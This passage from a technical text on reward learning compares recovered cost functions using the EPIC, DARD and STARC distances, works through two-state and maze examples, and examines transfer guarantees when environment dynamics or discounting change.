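Another approach is to compare two costs directly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* proposes a distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), that requires no policy and ignores certain differences that don't affect which policies are optimal. EPIC is defined for rewards, but it also works for costs because reversing the sign of both functions leaves it unchanged.

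The first step removes shaping. It replaces the cost of each transition by

c(s, a, s′) + γE[c(s′, A, S′)] − E[c(s, A, S′)] − γE[c(S, A, S′)],

where the states S and S′ and the action A are random and independent. Shaping with Φ adds −Φ(s) to the cost of every transition out of s. It therefore adds the same amount to the average cost of leaving s, which the third term subtracts. The second term cancels γΦ(s′) in the same way, and the last removes the constant that remains.

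The second step removes scale by computing the Pearson correlation ρ between the two adjusted costs over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 when the adjusted costs are perfectly positively correlated and 1 when they are perfectly negatively correlated.

The table shows EPIC applied to costs from earlier sections, with all states, actions and possible transitions equally likely. In the two-state environment, the true excess costs are 0 for actions that end in R and 0.9 for actions that end in L. Subtracting their average gives adjusted true costs of −0.45 and 0.45.

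| Recovered cost | Largest error in V* | EPIC distance | Largest true loss from L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2c | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c shaped with Φ(L) = −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| True values, "always stay" optimal | 0 | 0.71 | 9 |
| True values, "stay in L, leave R" optimal | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| True values, trivial | 0 | Undefined | 9 |

The value check is wrong on all five rows, and EPIC is right on the first four. In the last row, the adjusted cost is zero everywhere, so the correlation is undefined. An experimenter should treat an undefined correlation as a failure.

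EPIC also comes with a theorem about the true loss. From the starting states, the policy induced by ĉ loses at most

16K‖c‖₂D/(1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖c‖₂ measures the size of the true cost. K depends on the coverage distribution. At every time step, neither the induced policy nor the optimal one may make any transition more than K times as often as it appears in that distribution. So as D shrinks to zero the loss does too, which is what no bound based on optimal values alone could promise.

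The constants are large, though. Even with K = 1, ‖c‖₂ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 160D, so a correlation of 0.992 still allows a loss of 10. K is always at least 1, and for uniform coverage of a 9 × 9 grid with four actions, the general guarantee only limits it to at most 26,244.

A poor choice of coverage can also hide an error. The paper includes a reward called Mirage, designed for a maze in which a simulated point has to get round a wall to a goal. Mirage equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it pays more than the goal does. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from random actions and 0.00005 on an expert's transitions, but 0.40 on a mixture of the two. Policies trained on Mirage did terribly, so the mixture was the right coverage to use.

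When c is hidden, EPIC still needs a second cost to compare with ĉ. The paper suggests building a proxy from a large set of human judgements. EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality, so if the proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward and ĉ is within 0.05 of the proxy, ĉ is within 0.1 of the true reward. But someone still has to establish how close the proxy is to the true reward. The paper also suggests looking for clusters of similar costs learned by different methods or from different data. That seems weaker to me than a proxy, because methods trained on the same demonstrations can make the same mistake.

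### Transitions that cannot occur

EPIC's first step averages rewards over transitions whose next states are drawn independently of the current state, including transitions the agent could not make in one step. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) object in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward can be meaningless on such transitions. Their example is a home robot that teleports across a room. The training data contains nothing like this, so the network's output for it is arbitrary, yet EPIC includes that output in its averages.

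One reward built to demonstrate the problem equals a shaped version of the true reward on feasible transitions and is random noise on all others. Policies trained on it did as well as policies trained on the true reward. EPIC, computed on transitions from random actions, still gave it a distance of 0.53 from the true reward in a robot-arm task and 0.64 in a task with moving obstacles.

Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws the next states in those averages from a model of the environment. Shaping still cancels, and the noisy reward gets a distance of 0. The more practical test compared two learned rewards in the robot-arm task, the first fitted by regression on reward labels and the second learned from preferences. Policies trained on the first earned 82.3 on average, and those trained on the second earned 32.8. EPIC wrongly placed the second reward closer to the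 true one (0.165, against 0.182 for the first), while DARD correctly placed the first closer (0.050, against 0.064 for the second). DARD worked about as well with a learned model of the environment as with the simulator.

DARD distances are hard to interpret on their own. In the robot-arm task, a reward at a distance of 0.064 led to a loss of more than half the return, while in the obstacle task, a reward at a larger distance of 0.11 led to a return slightly above that of the true reward. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD is sensitive to noise when nearby transitions all have similar rewards, as they do in robotics with short time steps. DARD assumes that the dynamics will stay roughly the same after training.

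Skalse describes a later family of distances, called STARC, and two properties that such a distance should have. A distance is sound if a small value guarantees a small worst-case loss, relative to the range of values that policies can have. It is complete if a large value guarantees that some change of policy does no worse under one reward but much worse under the other. The difference between optimal value functions is neither sound, as the swapped costs in the one-state environment show, nor complete, as 2c shows.

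STARC distances use the environment's transition law and discount factor to remove differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, then rescale both rewards and measure the remaining difference. Any two sound and complete distances agree up to constant factors, and each is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way in that particular environment.

### A correct policy that fails elsewhere

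Suppose the recovered cost ĉ in the two-state environment is 1 for leaving L, 0.6 for staying there, 0 for staying in R and −0.4 for leaving R. Its optimal values are 1 at L and 0 at R, the same as under c. Only the correct policy is optimal, and both wrong actions have an excess cost of 0.5, so there are no near-ties. The EPIC distance from c is 0 when the coverage includes only the four possible transitions, so ĉ passes every test so far.

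Suppose the environment changes so that an attempt to leave L succeeds only 5% of the time. Under the true cost, an agent that keeps trying has an expected total of 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 6.9, and an agent that stays incurs 10. Under ĉ, the total for trying is still about 6.9, but the total for staying is only 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. The induced policy therefore stays in L, and its true total is about 3.1 higher than if it kept trying.

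The problem is that ĉ has the old dynamics built in. Up to scale, it is c plus a shaping term, and the term for leaving L assumes that the agent arrives in R. When the move fails, the agent still incurs the cost computed for arriving. If ĉ also depended on the next state and assigned a cost of 0.6 to a failed move, its optimal policy would be the right one at any success rate.

This ĉ fails only when the success rate drops below about 7%. But another cost, with 0.2 for staying in L, −0.8 for leaving R, and the other two entries unchanged, also gives the correct values and policy in the original environment. It fails at any success rate below 44%.

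With broader coverage, EPIC would have detected the problem. If all eight combinations of state, action and next state are equally likely, including failed moves, the distance between ĉ and c rises from 0 to 0.21. The narrower coverage leaves out failed moves, which happen in the new environment, so no finite K exists and the theorem gives no bound there.

Costs that depend on the next state create another difficulty. Suppose an altered cost matches the true cost except that a failed move from L costs 2 instead of 1. Moves never fail in the original environment, so the two costs agree on everything that can happen there. In the new environment, trying to leave L would cost about 13.4 under the altered cost, so the agent stays and again loses 3.1. EPIC's use of impossible transitions helps here, so it gives a distance of 0.11 even with the narrow coverage. Wulfe and colleagues accept that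 treating such rewards as different could be justified when the dynamics are unknown.

Skalse proves that this problem is general. If rewards may depend on the next state, and the transition laws of two environments differ for even one state and action, then a reward inferred from behaviour in the first isn't guaranteed to be good for the second. Some rewards that fit the same behaviour are at, or arbitrarily close to, the maximum STARC distance from each other in the second environment. Even a small change in the dynamics is enough, because the proof puts no limit on the size of the unobserved rewards.

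A similar theorem covers a change in the discount factor. If ĉ is the cost that assigns 0.6 to staying in L, lowering γ below 0.4 makes the agent stay in L and leave R, the reverse of the correct policy.

None of this can happen when a state-only cost is recovered correctly, because ĉ then equals c under any dynamics and discount factor.

But restricting an algorithm to state-only costs doesn't ensure that it finds the right cost. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* tested several learned rewards in the maze and in a second version with the wall moved, where policies from the first maze run straight into the wall. For each reward, it trained new policies in both mazes and scored them with the true reward. Higher returns are better, and the distances use the mixed coverage.

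| Reward used for training | EPIC distance from the true reward | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.03 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.06 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial method, state-only | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial method, state and action | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

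The two rewards closest to the truth worked in both mazes. The rewards learned by the two adversarial methods, the inverse reinforcement learning methods in the table, failed in both, although the state-only version did slightly better. Yet the policies these methods trained alongside their rewards scored −5.43 and −5.05 in the original maze, close to the best possible. An experimenter who looked only at those policies would have concluded that the rewards worked.

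With the wall moved, training on the preference reward gave higher returns than training on the true reward, so these returns also reflect how well the training worked.

An analyst who knows how the dynamics will change can test a policy in advance. Brown and Niekum's sampled costs depend only on the state, so the analyst could compute the policy's loss under each of them in the new environment too. If the sampled costs have different optimal policies there, the bound will be high, even if they all had the same one in the original environment.

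### What a transfer theorem guarantees

Zhao and colleagues prove a guarantee for using a recovered cost in a new environment with the same states and actions. As in the earlier guarantee, the recovered cost must never be below its target. This condition applies to each cost entry separately, so a change in the dynamics can't break it. The recovered cost must also be accurate for the states and actions that a good policy will need in the new environment.

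The guarantee requires that, for some coefficient C, a near-optimal policy in the new environment takes each action in each state, at each time step, at most C times as often as the policy that collected the original data did. For tasks with H steps, S states and A actions, reaching an accuracy of ε then takes at most on the order of H⁴S²AC/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. With that much data, the earlier bound on the loss also holds in the new environment.

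Expert demonstrations alone may not meet this condition. In the two-state environment, an expert that starts in L is in R from the second step on. When moves usually fail, a good policy is still trying to leave L at the second step 95% of the time, but the expert's data never include L at that step, so C is infinite. If the data come from a policy that picks actions at random, and the expert only labels what it would have done in each state, C is at most 4.

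The theorem measures the loss under the cost determined by the analyst's chosen pair (V, e), not under c. In discounted form, the pair with V = 1 in L and 0 in R, and e = 0.5 for both wrong actions, gives the same ĉ that failed when moves became unreliable. With unlimited data, the algorithm would reproduce ĉ exactly and the guaranteed loss under ĉ would be zero, but the agent would stay in L and lose 3.1 under c.
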